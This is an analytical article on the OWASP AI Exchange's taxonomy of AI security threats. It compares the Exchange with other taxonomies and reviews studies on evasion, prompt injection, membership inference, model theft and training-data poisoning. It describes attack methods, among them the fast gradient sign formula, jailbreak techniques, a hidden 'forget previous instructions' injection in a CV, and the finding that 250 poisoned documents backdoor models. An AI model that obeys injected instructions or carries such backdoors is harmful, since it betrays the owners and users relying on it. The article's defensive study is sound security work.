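# The OWASP AI Exchange threat taxonomy: threats through use, development-time threats and runtime threats

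## How the Exchange sorts threats to AI systems, and why

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to what attackers can do to AI systems and what the people who build and run those systems can do about it. It is a project of OWASP, a nonprofit foundation best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. Rob van der Veer, now Chief AI Officer at the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded it in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide" and renamed it a year later. By October 2026, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, it had over 170 authors and over 300 pages, all free of copyright. Its contributors had supplied 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for the EU's AI Act. The editors revise the text continuously, so any statement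 about its contents needs a date. The December 2025 copy of the same overview listed 70 authors and 200 pages.

The Exchange's vocabulary combines terms from machine learning and ordinary software security. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, from a handful in a simple regression to billions in a large language model. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a body of example data. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. For example, a spam filter takes an email as input and outputs whether it is spam.

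In security, an asset is something worth protecting, and AI systems have assets that other programs lack, such as training data, parameters and the model's behaviour. An impact is the harm an attack does to an asset's confidentiality (someone unauthorised reads it), integrity (someone unauthorised changes it) or availability (authorised users cannot use it). The attack surface is where and how an attacker can reach the system. A control is a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful.

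### Two questions, three groups

The Exchange gives each of its three groups of threats a chapter. Input threats are attacks that use crafted inputs to a deployed model. The best-known is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a language model reads. Development-time threats are attacks on data, model or suppliers while an organisation prepares the data and trains or obtains the model. One example is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. Runtime conventional threats are ordinary attacks on the running system with consequences specific to AI, such as breaking into a server to copy users' prompts.

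Two yes-or-no questions are enough to produce this scheme. The first is whether the system is already in operation. If it is not, the attack is a development-time threat. If it is, the second question is whether the attack goes through inference, which makes it an input threat rather than a runtime conventional threat. The Exchange does not set this out as a procedure, but the definitions in the August 2026 copy of its *AI Security Overview* amount to one. The home page of the OWASP AI Exchange describes runtime conventional threats as attacks on the system in operation "apart from the input attacks". Defining them as the remainder ensures that every attack on a running system fits a category, but the attacks in this group need not have much in common.

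Two words in the category names can mislead. "Conventional" describes the attacker's method, but the OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* points out that development-time attacks are mostly conventional too. Breaking into a training database, for example, takes the same skills as breaking into any other database. Development-time and runtime conventional attacks differ in when they happen. "Input" describes the means of attack rather than the target, so stealing users' inputs from a server log is a runtime conventional attack, which the Exchange calls an input data leak.

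The two questions also classify each step of an attack separately. For example, an intruder might plant poisoned samples in a training database and, months later, send the finished model the input that triggers the corrupted behaviour. The August 2026 overview treats this as several threats in one, and the answers to the two questions differ from step to step.

The Exchange covers only attacks on AI-specific assets. It leaves a company's customer database to other security guides, even if the same application contains a chatbot. It excludes hallucination (when a model presents fabricated content as fact) and bias against groups of people because neither needs an attacker, and it excludes the use of AI to write malware because the AI system is not the target. Some of its controls also help with problems that aren't attacks. Human oversight and limits on a model's permissions reduce the harm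 whether somebody has manipulated the model or it has made a mistake, and the controls include testing for unwanted bias even though the Exchange doesn't list bias as a threat. The Exchange defines AI broadly, including rule-based expert systems and even lookup tables built from statistics.

Older material uses other names for the groups.

| Current name (2026) | Earlier names |
|---|---|
| Input threats | Threats through use |
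| Development-time threats | No change |
| Runtime conventional security threats | Runtime application security threats; Runtime security threats (December 2025) |

OWASP AI Exchange's August 2026 chapter, *Input threats*, still lists the older phrase "threats through use" as a synonym for input threats, along with "inference-time attacks" and "runtime adversarial attacks".

At least one threat, prompt injection, has also changed groups. An early version of the OWASP AI Exchange is still on OWASP's main website. It is undated but probably from around 2023, since it credits van der Veer with 31 years of experience and the December 2025 copy credits him with 33. That version lists prompt injection under application security threats, which became today's runtime conventional group, but lists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) as a threat through use. The current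 edition lists prompt injection among the input threats. By the two questions it clearly belongs there, because the injected instructions do nothing until the model reads them, but this was not obvious at first even to the people who defined the groups.

### The argument from controls

The early version also explains that the editors organised threats by attack surface, "and not by impact", because they wanted to link each threat to its controls, and "these controls vary per attack surface". Their example is model theft. An attacker can steal a model in three ways, and the Exchange puts each in a different chapter. The table uses the current names and the controls in the August 2026 overview.

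| What the attacker does | Group and current name | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the model's inputs and outputs and trains a copy on them | Input threat: model exfiltration | Access control, limits on the rate of queries, monitoring of use, detection of suspicious series of inputs |
| Takes the parameters or the modelling process from the engineering environment, for instance from a data scientist's version-control system | Development-time threat: direct development-time model leak | Security of the development environment |
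| Breaks into the network and reads the parameters from a file on the live system | Runtime conventional threat: direct runtime model leak | Confidentiality measures for the stored model, protected hardware, obfuscation of the model |

In every row the owner loses the confidentiality of the model. The early version accurately calls the impacts "similar", since a copy trained on outputs only approximates the original, while a stolen file is the original. The controls hardly overlap. A customer can still train a copy on the model's outputs if the parameter file is encrypted, and limiting queries does not stop an intruder from copying the repository. A chapter called "model theft" would have to present all these defences together and then explain that each works against only one of the three attacks. The work also falls to different people. The August 2026 overview describes input and output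 filtering as typically a job for data scientists, whereas securing servers and repositories extends what a security department already does.

This argument is good for controls that prevent attacks but weaker for controls that limit the damage afterwards. An email assistant that an attacker has turned against its owner can send the same harmful messages whether the attacker used prompt injection or poisoned the training data, and taking away its permission to send mail unsupervised helps equally in both cases. The early version discusses prevention in the chapter for each group, but puts the controls that soften the effects of unwanted behaviour in a general chapter because they are the same whatever the cause. The 2026 edition keeps that arrangement. Its general chapter has one part on limiting data, which reduces what can leak, and another on limiting unwanted behaviour, which reduces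 what a manipulated model can do. These parts are in effect organised by impact, so "not by impact" is accurate for the three threat chapters but not for the guide as a whole.

### Goals, impacts and the matrix

The Exchange does have a classification of harms. The August 2026 overview starts from three attacker goals, which it calls disclose, deceive and disrupt, and lists six impacts under them:

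- Disclose: loss of confidentiality of training or test data.
- Disclose: loss of confidentiality of the model as intellectual property, meaning its parameters or the process and data behind them.
- Disclose: loss of confidentiality of input or augmentation data. Augmentation data is whatever the system adds to a model's input at runtime, such as system prompts, retrieved documents or an agent's memory.
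- Deceive: loss of integrity of the model's behaviour.
- Disrupt: loss of availability of the model.
- Disrupt or disclose: harm of any kind to assets that are not specific to AI.

The December 2025 copy had the same six, except that the third covered input data alone.

One of these boundaries depends on the attacker's intentions. The overview classifies unwanted model behaviour as a loss of integrity if the purpose is to deceive users, and as a loss of availability if the purpose is to disrupt normal operations. For example, someone could poison a bank's fraud detector to make it approve one criminal's payments, which is deception, or block everybody's, which is disruption. The technique may be identical, and an engineer looking at the damaged model may have trouble telling which was meant. The two questions behind the three groups avoid this problem because they concern when and how the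 attacker got in. This also favours sorting by surface, although the Exchange's editors do not make that argument.

The AI security matrix lists threats first by asset and impact, then by attack surface. The matrix in the early version was organized by attack surface and lifecycle, but the editors have since changed the order. A grid of the current entries, with impacts down the side and the three threat groups across the top, shows both orders at once.

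| Asset and impact | Input threats | Development-time threats | Runtime conventional threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of model behaviour | Direct and indirect prompt injection; evasion (data crafted to force a wrong decision) | Data poisoning; direct model poisoning (tampering with the model itself); supply-chain model poisoning | Runtime model poisoning |
| Confidentiality of training data | Disclosure in output; model inversion (reconstructing training data by querying the model); membership inference (testing whether someone's data was in the training set) | Development-time data leak | None listed |
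| Confidentiality of the model | Model exfiltration | Direct development-time model leak | Direct runtime model leak |
| Availability of model behaviour | AI resource exhaustion (overloading the model) | None listed | None listed |
| Confidentiality of input data | None listed | None listed | Input data leak |
| Any asset, any impact | None listed | Generic development-environment and supply-chain threats | Output contains conventional injection (such as a hostile script in a model's reply); generic runtime threats |

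As the grid shows, sorting threats by attack surface can spread a single concern across several chapters. A hospital that trains its own model and worries mainly that patients' records will leak from the training data has to read parts of two chapters. One describes an intruder in the training database. The other describes an outsider who enters a patient's details into the finished model and infers from its response whether the patient was in the training set. Someone worried about an attacker manipulating the model's behaviour needs all three chapters.

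The Exchange answers this complaint with the matrix, which is sufficient for navigation because readers can find a harm in the left-hand column and follow the row. The "periodic table" in the same overview adds the controls to a listing by asset, impact and attack surface, and the questions for choosing relevant threats are also organized by impact. Readers can therefore start with a harm and find the detailed advice under the relevant attack surface.

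The matrix is less reliable as an inventory. Its description changed from "all threats" in the December 2025 copy to "the key threats" by August 2026. It has no row for augmentation data, although the list of impacts on the same page includes it and the text discusses both manipulating and leaking such data. The only availability threat it lists is resource exhaustion, so the sabotaged fraud detector has no obvious cell. It also assigns generic development-environment threats to the runtime surface, which looks like a mistake, and the grid above corrects it.

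### How other taxonomies sort

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the standard American reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which numbers it AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by type of AI system, stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its chapters are organized much like the Exchange, but its index groups attacks by what they violate: availability, integrity, privacy or, for generative AI, the rules against misuse. The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, which names a route rather than a harm. Because the index is organized mainly by harm, prompt injection appears in it four times, once under each kind of violation. The Exchange instead divides a single harm, model theft, among several attack surfaces.

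The NIST document, however, puts countermeasures in its chapters, which are organized by class of attack. The chapters for predictive AI cover evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and those for generative AI cover supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. Only the privacy chapter is named after a harm. This is modest independent support for van der Veer's editors, because another group with a different index also found it convenient to write about mitigations attack by attack.

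A taxonomy based on harm makes more sense when its users have to estimate the cost of losses. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, defines nine threat domains and links each to confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational losses, to help firms estimate costs and set money aside. Bias, unreliable outputs and drift (the decay of a model's accuracy as the world changes) each get a domain because these failures cost a firm money whether or not anyone attacked it.

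Huwyler tested the scheme on 133 cases from the public AI Incident Database and found a place for every one. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%) and unreliable outputs for another 36. Full coverage is a weak test when one domain is broad enough to hold most of the sample. It also doesn't show whether a second person would have chosen the same domains. Extraction attacks, for example, appear under both "Adversarial" and "IP Threat". By design, the Exchange leaves out a sizeable share of publicly recorded AI incidents. The 36 cases of unreliable output involve no attack on an AI system by Huwyler's definition, and the misuse domain includes deepfakes and disinformation, which use AI as a tool rather than target it.

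The networking company Cisco sorts threats by the attacker's motive. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 attacker objectives and place each of 40 techniques under one of them. Direct prompt injection, for example, goes under "goal hijacking". They concede that a technique often serves several objectives, so the choice of one is partly convention. The Exchange avoids this difficulty because an attacker's route is usually easier to establish than a motive. But sorting by route scatters similar harms across categories, and the Exchange needs its matrix to group them.

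### Whether people sort threats alike

A taxonomy is of limited use if competent people classify the same threat differently. No published study appears to have tested whether practitioners agree when they sort threats into the Exchange's three groups. The nearest evidence comes from other taxonomies.

In *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with backgrounds in security and agent development classified 11 scenarios involving AI agents. Six scenarios asked where the risk entered the system and five asked what technical effect it had. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects. This gives some support to sorting by surface, but 11 scenarios are very few, and the scheme's designers chose them as representative. All of the attacks in the benchmark are also indirect prompt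 injections, which the Exchange would class as input threats, so the result cannot show whether people agree on the boundaries between the Exchange's groups. Participants rated the entry-point categories as less distinct from one another than the effect categories (3.91 against 4.18 out of 5), even though they applied them more consistently.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on attacks against AI agents, used two coders. Between them they identified 367 distinct attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists, partly because one coder might split what the other had merged. On 159 attacks that both had recorded, they chose the same primary class 78.62% of the time, a kappa of 0.75. They agreed on just 40.91% of cases when recording which part of a system a safeguard acts on. The classes differ from the Exchange's, and the coders were reviewing papers, not defending a system. The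 40.91% figure is still relevant to the Exchange's reasoning, which relies on the kind of attack reliably indicating where a control belongs.

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how a system could be attacked. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to one company's email-processing system. One of them, ThreatFinderAI, draws part of its threat catalogue from the Exchange. Seven of the company's developers rated it highest on every dimension, though they had only read a report of the results and had not used the methods themselves. None of the three methods found a supply-chain threat, even though the system depends on a language model from an outside supplier. The Exchange's development-time chapter has an entry for this kind of threat.

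## Input threats: attacks made by using the model

An attacker who uses crafted inputs needs only the access of an ordinary user. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, the Exchange's current chapter on these attacks, covers evasion, prompt injection, three ways of extracting training data from a model, model exfiltration and resource exhaustion. Since May 2026, OWASP has added an entry for forged messages between AI agents.

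### Evasion

In an evasion attack, an attacker gives a model data crafted to make it decide wrongly. For example, a fraud detector passes a fraudulent payment, or a car misreads a traffic sign. This harms the integrity of the model's behaviour, though the model works normally on other inputs. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, which are the same for a yes-or-no classifier. The attacker can spread tiny changes over the whole input or concentrate a visible change in one place, such as a sticker on a road sign. The concentrated change also works on physical objects that a camera will photograph.

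How the attacker finds the right change depends on what they know. With perfect knowledge, meaning the model's architecture and parameters, they can calculate it. During training, a loss function J measures how wrong the model's output is, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce J. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase J. The best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the change p as

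p = ε·sign(∇x J(θ, x, l))

Here x is the input, l its correct label and θ the parameters. The gradient ∇x J is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, giving how fast the loss rises with that number. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and ε sets the size of the step. Every number in the input therefore moves by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

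A linear model shows why such small steps are enough. Suppose a classifier scores a 10-by-10-pixel image by multiplying each of the 100 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. It reports a stop sign if the score is above zero. With ε = 0.05, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 100 lower it by 0.5. An image that scored 0.4 now scores −0.1, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.05, because most of the changes would cancel out. The attacker's advantage also grows with the size of the image. With 10,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the shift is 50, although each pixel still changes by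 only 0.05. Neural networks aren't linear, but over small changes they are often close enough for the method to work.

An attacker with zero knowledge of the model's internals has to experiment with inputs. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate each slope by submitting two nearly identical inputs and comparing the scores. For the 100-pixel classifier, estimating the whole gradient would take 101 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the point where the label changes, and each query gives less information. An attacker who knows something about the model, such as its architecture or training data, can shorten the search.

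The Exchange lists two further subtypes. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a different model. In evasion after poisoning, the input contains a trigger that someone planted during training, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a weakness.

OWASP acknowledges that filters for unusual inputs are a poor defence against evasion, because attackers design their inputs to resemble normal ones. Stickers and other visible patches are easier to detect. Developers can also add adversarial examples with correct labels to the training set, but training then takes more computation, and this may not help against new attack methods.

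### Prompt injection

Prompt injection uses misleading instructions, whereas evasion uses misleading data. In the direct form, the user is the attacker and may, for example, tell the model to ignore previous instructions. The attack is a jailbreak if it aims to defeat the safety training that a supplier has given the model. Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the model's aims, for example by appealing to its helpfulness to get a forbidden answer. Others encode the request in a form that the safety training did not cover but the model can still interpret. An attacker can also spread the request over many turns, so that a model that refuses at first can later comply and a filter that checks each message separately detects little wrong.

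Direct injection can produce offensive output, leak secrets or trigger an action the user has no right to perform. Usually only the attacker sees the output, unless several users share the same context. Indirect injection has different victims. A third party hides instructions in content that an application later inserts into a prompt. In the Exchange's example, a job applicant uses white text on a white background to tell the reader to forget previous instructions and invite the applicant. The recruiter sees a normal application, but the language model also receives the hidden text.

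OWASP traces the problem to the prompt, which carries data and instructions in the same channel. Parameterised queries solved a similar problem in databases by keeping commands separate from the values a user supplies. Language models have no equivalent. An application can mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marks, but with most current models there is no guarantee that this will work. The Exchange therefore recommends seven layers of protection and advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed. Two layers, the model's alignment and the filtering of inputs and outputs, are meant to stop an injection from working. The other five limit the damage through oversight and restricted permissions.

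### Getting training data out of a model

Three input threats harm the confidentiality of training data. The simplest is disclosure in output, in which a model reproduces a phone number or a confidential passage from its training set. The leaked material can also come from the input, including documents the application has added to the prompt. An attacker may provoke the disclosure, but it can also happen in normal use. It then falls outside the Exchange's definition of an input threat, because nobody has crafted the input.

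Model inversion reconstructs training data that the attacker doesn't have. For example, an attacker might start with a random image and keep altering it to raise a face-recognition model's confidence that it shows a particular person. The image may come to resemble that person's photographs in the training set.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tests whether it was in the training set. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples they trained on, so an unusually high score suggests that the record was included. The attacker learns only whether it was, which matters if membership is itself a secret. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* gives the example of a model that predicts criminal careers from the histories of offenders, where anyone in the training set is a convicted or alleged criminal.

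Inversion and membership inference are both easier if the model has overfitted, meaning that it has stored details of individual examples instead of general patterns. The Exchange therefore lists keeping the model small as one of its controls.

### Membership inference on language models

The early version of the OWASP AI Exchange rated inversion and membership inference "low to zero risks for GenAI" and advised owners of generative models to ignore inversion. In October 2026, OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* still gave this rating, with the word "typically" added. Several recent studies can be used to test the rating for membership inference.

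Most of them report AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried an attack that few real attackers would have the computing power to run. They trained over 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random subsets of a collection of web text, so any given text was in the training data of some models but not others. For each text, they compared how well the two sets of models predicted it and checked which set the target model resembled. Each attack used 128 of these reference models. The target models went through their training data once, and the amount of data followed a standard rule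 of 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition made the attack more successful, with AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model went through half as much data twice.

The result for model size fits poorly with the Exchange's advice to keep models small. The most exposed target had 85 million parameters, and the billion-parameter model, at 0.553, was among the least exposed. Size alone is a poor predictor of exposure when the training data grows with the model.

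Later benchmarks used models whose developers have published the training data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) took snapshots of the Pythia language models at training step 97,000 of 143,000 and compared texts the models had already processed with texts they would process later. Classifiers with no access to the model could not tell the two sets apart, so a successful attack had to use information from the model itself. Existing attacks had little success. With false alarms held to 1%, MoPe found training texts at about 2.5 times the rate of guessing on a 70-million-parameter model, but it did worse on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) extended the test to later stages of training and removed outside texts that also appeared in the training data. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than any other kind.

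*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a much higher figure, an AUC of 0.958 on 1,650 Wikipedia texts. Its test counts old articles as training data and new ones as non-training data. The controlled benchmarks are better evidence, because a classifier can do well on this test by learning to tell old articles from new ones. Hayes and colleagues raise this objection to date-based tests in general.

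The Exchange's "low" rating is therefore fair for an ordinary text that a model saw once among billions of others. It is much less reliable for fine-tuning, in which an organisation trains an existing model further on a smaller set of its own data, such as customers' emails. According to *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), earlier attacks that used only the model's generated text barely worked on the original training data but were highly effective on fine-tuning data. The study's new text-only attack did about as well against five open models as attacks that use the model's probabilities, so hiding these confidence scores offers limited protection.

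None of this tests inversion. A low risk of membership inference also doesn't mean that a model won't reproduce its training data, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

### Copying the model and exhausting it

Model exfiltration, in which the attacker trains a copy on the model's inputs and outputs, can give a competitor the benefit of the owner's expensive work or give an attacker a private copy on which to rehearse evasion. The copy may also lack the original's protections against harmful output. OWASP attributes this point to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which made the claim about exfiltration by competitors in February 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible because whoever trains a copy chooses which answers to include and can leave out the refusals. The technique is also called distillation, and developers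 use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

Exfiltration is difficult to prevent if customers may use the model intensively, since their use can look much like a thief's. The Exchange also lists watermarking, in which the owner builds a hidden marker into the model to identify copies later. Watermarking works better against stolen files than against exfiltration, because owners usually tie the marker to unusual inputs, and an attacker collecting ordinary questions and answers is unlikely to copy it.

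Resource exhaustion harms availability or costs the owner money. An attacker can send too many requests, or a few "sponge" inputs that take unusually long to process. If the owner pays an outside supplier for each use, the attack may raise the bill without stopping the service.

### Counting queries

These attacks can be treated as a group because many of them require experiments. Someone searching for an evasive input, reconstructing a face or copying a model has to query the target many times. The Exchange therefore lists several controls common to these attacks: restricting who can use the model, limiting how often they can use it, monitoring use, and looking for suspicious series of inputs. For example, a long run of nearly identical inputs suggests a search for an evasive one, and inputs that systematically cover every kind of question suggest an attempt to copy the model.

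OWASP illustrates the value of a rate limit with an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query a minute from a single account, the attack takes just under seven days. The limit gives defenders that long to notice the attack, though it does not stop it. With ten accounts working in parallel, the attack takes less than 17 hours, so the chapter also recommends a cap on total use. Some systems, such as those for emergency dispatch or real-time fraud detection, cannot accept a strict limit.

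The chapter's estimates of how many queries each attack needs show where the argument holds. The last column applies the same limit of one query a minute.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion or model inversion without inside knowledge | Thousands | About 17 hours per thousand |
| Evasion with a visible patch | Tens | Often under an hour |
| Prompt injection or extraction of training data | Dozens to hundreds, or a ready-made prompt | Minutes to hours |
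| Membership inference | One for a known person, many for a long list | From a minute upwards |
| Model exfiltration | Grows with the variety of possible inputs | Depends on the model |
| Transfer attack | None while preparing | No delay |

Prompt injection is the most prominent threat in this group, but the shared controls suit it least. Rate limits seriously hinder attacks that take thousands of queries, but are only a minor obstacle to most prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never query the model. An innocent user with a valid account does, so limiting that user's access doesn't restrict the attacker. The Exchange still lists rate limits and access control for indirect injection because they hinder an attacker who wants to practise on the live system.

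### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids the target's rate limit by searching for an input that fools a surrogate, a model that does a similar job, and then submitting that input to the target. The attacker might download a surrogate, train one, steal the target or build a replica by exfiltration. The input often works on the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. The attack is more likely to succeed the more closely the surrogate resembles the target, so an exact copy works best. Even a closed model from another supplier can be a useful surrogate if that supplier's limits are looser.

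For transfer attacks, the Exchange therefore drops rate limiting, detecting suspicious series of inputs and hiding confidence scores from its list of controls, because none of them can interfere with a search run outside the defended system. It adds protection against model theft, unless the model is already public. Rate limiting still helps indirectly, because it slows an attacker who builds the surrogate by exfiltration. Detectors that examine each input separately can still catch the finished attack.

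This is a good argument for choosing controls for each attack separately, but it weakens the case for grouping input threats together. Transfer attacks and query-based searches are both input threats because they end with a crafted input to the deployed model. However, some of the most important defences against transfer attacks protect stored files and development environments.

### Cases at the edge of the group

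The OWASP AI Exchange has changed where it draws the line between misleading data (evasion) and misleading instructions (prompt injection). The early version kept prompt injection outside the threats through use and treated jailbreaks as a kind of evasion. It also advised owners of generative models to ignore evasion, so anyone who followed that advice would have skipped the entry on jailbreaks. By August 2025 OWASP had moved prompt injection to the threats through use, and the current chapter classifies jailbreaks as a form of direct prompt injection.

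Evasion and prompt injection are easy to tell apart in ordinary cases. A spammer who rewords an email to get past a filter is using evasion, and one who writes "mark this message as safe" is attempting prompt injection. The distinction is less clear for inputs that an attacker has optimised by computer. OWASP's examples of prompt injection include a harmless-looking product photo whose pixels someone has adjusted, using gradients, to make the model respond with toxic language. The photo contains no readable instruction, and the method is the one used for evasion. The Exchange classifies the attack by its effect on the model, which is defensible but has a practical drawback. It lists distortion of the input, such as adding noise or compressing an image, as a control for evasion but not for prompt injection, although distortion might well stop the photo attack too.

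Harvesting logs is a clearer misfit among input threats. The Exchange's definition of model exfiltration includes collecting inputs and outputs from logs or intercepting them in transit, which an attacker can do without crafting inputs or querying the model. This theft resembles an input data leak, a runtime conventional threat, and the natural defence is to secure the logs and connections. However, the specific controls listed for exfiltration concern use of the model or proof of ownership afterwards. Rate limits, for example, don't stop an attacker from copying records of other people's queries.

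The newest entry, agent message structure manipulation, covers attacks on the structured messages that AI agents exchange with each other and with software tools. In one of the chapter's examples, a malicious tool returns correctly formatted data with a changed recipient or file path, and the program coordinating the agents acts on it. If no model processes the altered field, the attack does not go through inference and belongs with the runtime conventional threats. Several of the recommended controls, including signed messages and protection against replaying old ones, come from ordinary network security. In another example, "prompt infection", a corrupted message spreads from one language model to the next. This attack works only because each model processes the message, which makes it a form of prompt injection.

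## Development-time threats: attacks on data, model and suppliers before deployment

The OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*, as it stood in early December 2026, identifies two attack surfaces, the engineering environment and the supply chain. The engineering environment consists of the organisation's own databases, code repositories and training machines. The supply chain is everything the organisation gets from elsewhere, including datasets, trained models, model hosting and tools for AI agents. The supplier can be another department of the same company.

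Although most of these attacks are conventional, the Exchange treats them separately from ordinary software security because data and model engineering bring new assets into the engineering environment. Most programmers can test their software on invented customer records and leave the real ones on the live system, but a model has to be trained on real records, so the development environment contains sensitive data. Anyone who can alter that data can also alter the finished model's behaviour, and a review of the source code won't reveal the change. Outside libraries that prepare data or run the training add to the exposure because they can access these assets even if they never become part of the live system.

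### Three routes to a poisoned model

An attacker can poison training data while it is in storage, in transit or at its supplier. In one of the Exchange's examples, an intruder adds pictures of houses labelled "fighter planes" to the training set of a missile's camera system. A good test set would probably expose this. A more careful attacker would mislabel only houses with white crosses on their doors, since testers are unlikely to include such houses. The attacker would later paint crosses on the houses they want the missile to hit.

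Poisoning can be sabotage, which affects ordinary inputs, or targeted poisoning, also called a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain a trigger. Backdoors are much harder to find because nobody can detect them by inspecting the parameters and most tests use normal inputs.

In direct model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters, training code or configuration, or replaces the whole model, without altering the training data. Some model files can also contain code that runs when an engineer loads them, so a tampered file may compromise the computer as well as the model.

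In supply-chain model poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model before the organisation obtains it. The unwanted behaviour may persist even if the organisation trains the model further on its own data.

These entries overlap. If someone poisons a supplier's training data and the supplier then sells the resulting model, the Exchange's descriptions of data poisoning and supply-chain poisoning both fit. The overlap is untidy but workable, because the supplier faces data poisoning while the customer faces supply-chain poisoning, and they can take different measures against it.

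An attack on a shop that retrains its recommendation model on customer reviews is harder to classify. The attacker opens fake accounts and praises a product so that the model will recommend it more often. The shop's system is already in operation and the attacker uses it like any customer, but the Exchange calls this data poisoning because the false reviews affect the model through the next round of training. The test therefore has to be whether the version of the model that the attacker wants to corrupt is in operation, not whether the service is.

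### Leaks from the engineering environment

The Exchange lists three things that can leak during development: training or test data, the model's parameters and architecture, and the code or configuration used to build the model. Training data can leak from a supplier's systems too. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model, for example, has to send its documents to the host's cloud.

Stolen parameters can be used in the same ways as a copy made by exfiltration. Stolen code and configuration can reveal how the owner prepared the data and trained the model, which may be more valuable than the parameters. The AI security matrix omits this third leak.

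### Ordinary and specialised controls

The Exchange recommends mainly ordinary security measures against leaks: encryption, restricted access, staff screening and monitoring, plus limiting the amount of sensitive data stored. It also recommends separate areas for preparing data and for training, so that an intruder in one cannot reach everything. Confidential computing, which uses hardware features to hide data even while a program is processing it, can keep the training data and parameters hidden even from the engineers.

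Federated learning is more specific to AI. For example, several hospitals could each train a model on their own patients' records and send only the resulting updates to a central server. No single break-in then exposes all the records, but a dishonest server operator may be able to reconstruct some of them from the updates, and any participant can try to poison the shared model.

Ordinary security also helps prevent poisoning, but it can't show whether outside data is trustworthy, so the Exchange adds controls specific to machine learning.

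| Control | What engineers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Add clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones | Doubtful against backdoors |
| Data quality control | Look for statistical outliers, odd patterns of neuron activity, or examples that make the model worse | Attackers can imitate normal data, and filters may discard rare but valid examples |
| Training data distortion | Add noise or compress images to break up triggers | Does not stop anyone who can alter the data afterwards |
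| Model ensemble | Train several models on random parts of the data and ignore one that disagrees | Works less well the more poison there is |
| Poison-robust model | Remove inessential neurons, or retrain on clean data | After training, requires access to the parameters |

Only the last of these can repair a finished model. One form of it, selective amnesia, retrains the model on randomly labelled data so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then restores the task with a small set of correct examples. The Exchange reports that this takes about a thirtieth of the time of training from scratch, but that figure comes from MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

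### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that share matters. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and some smaller models also had runs with half or double that amount.

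The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

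Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

However, the figure of 250 is easy to overgeneralise. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. They also measured the pretraining backdoors before any safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

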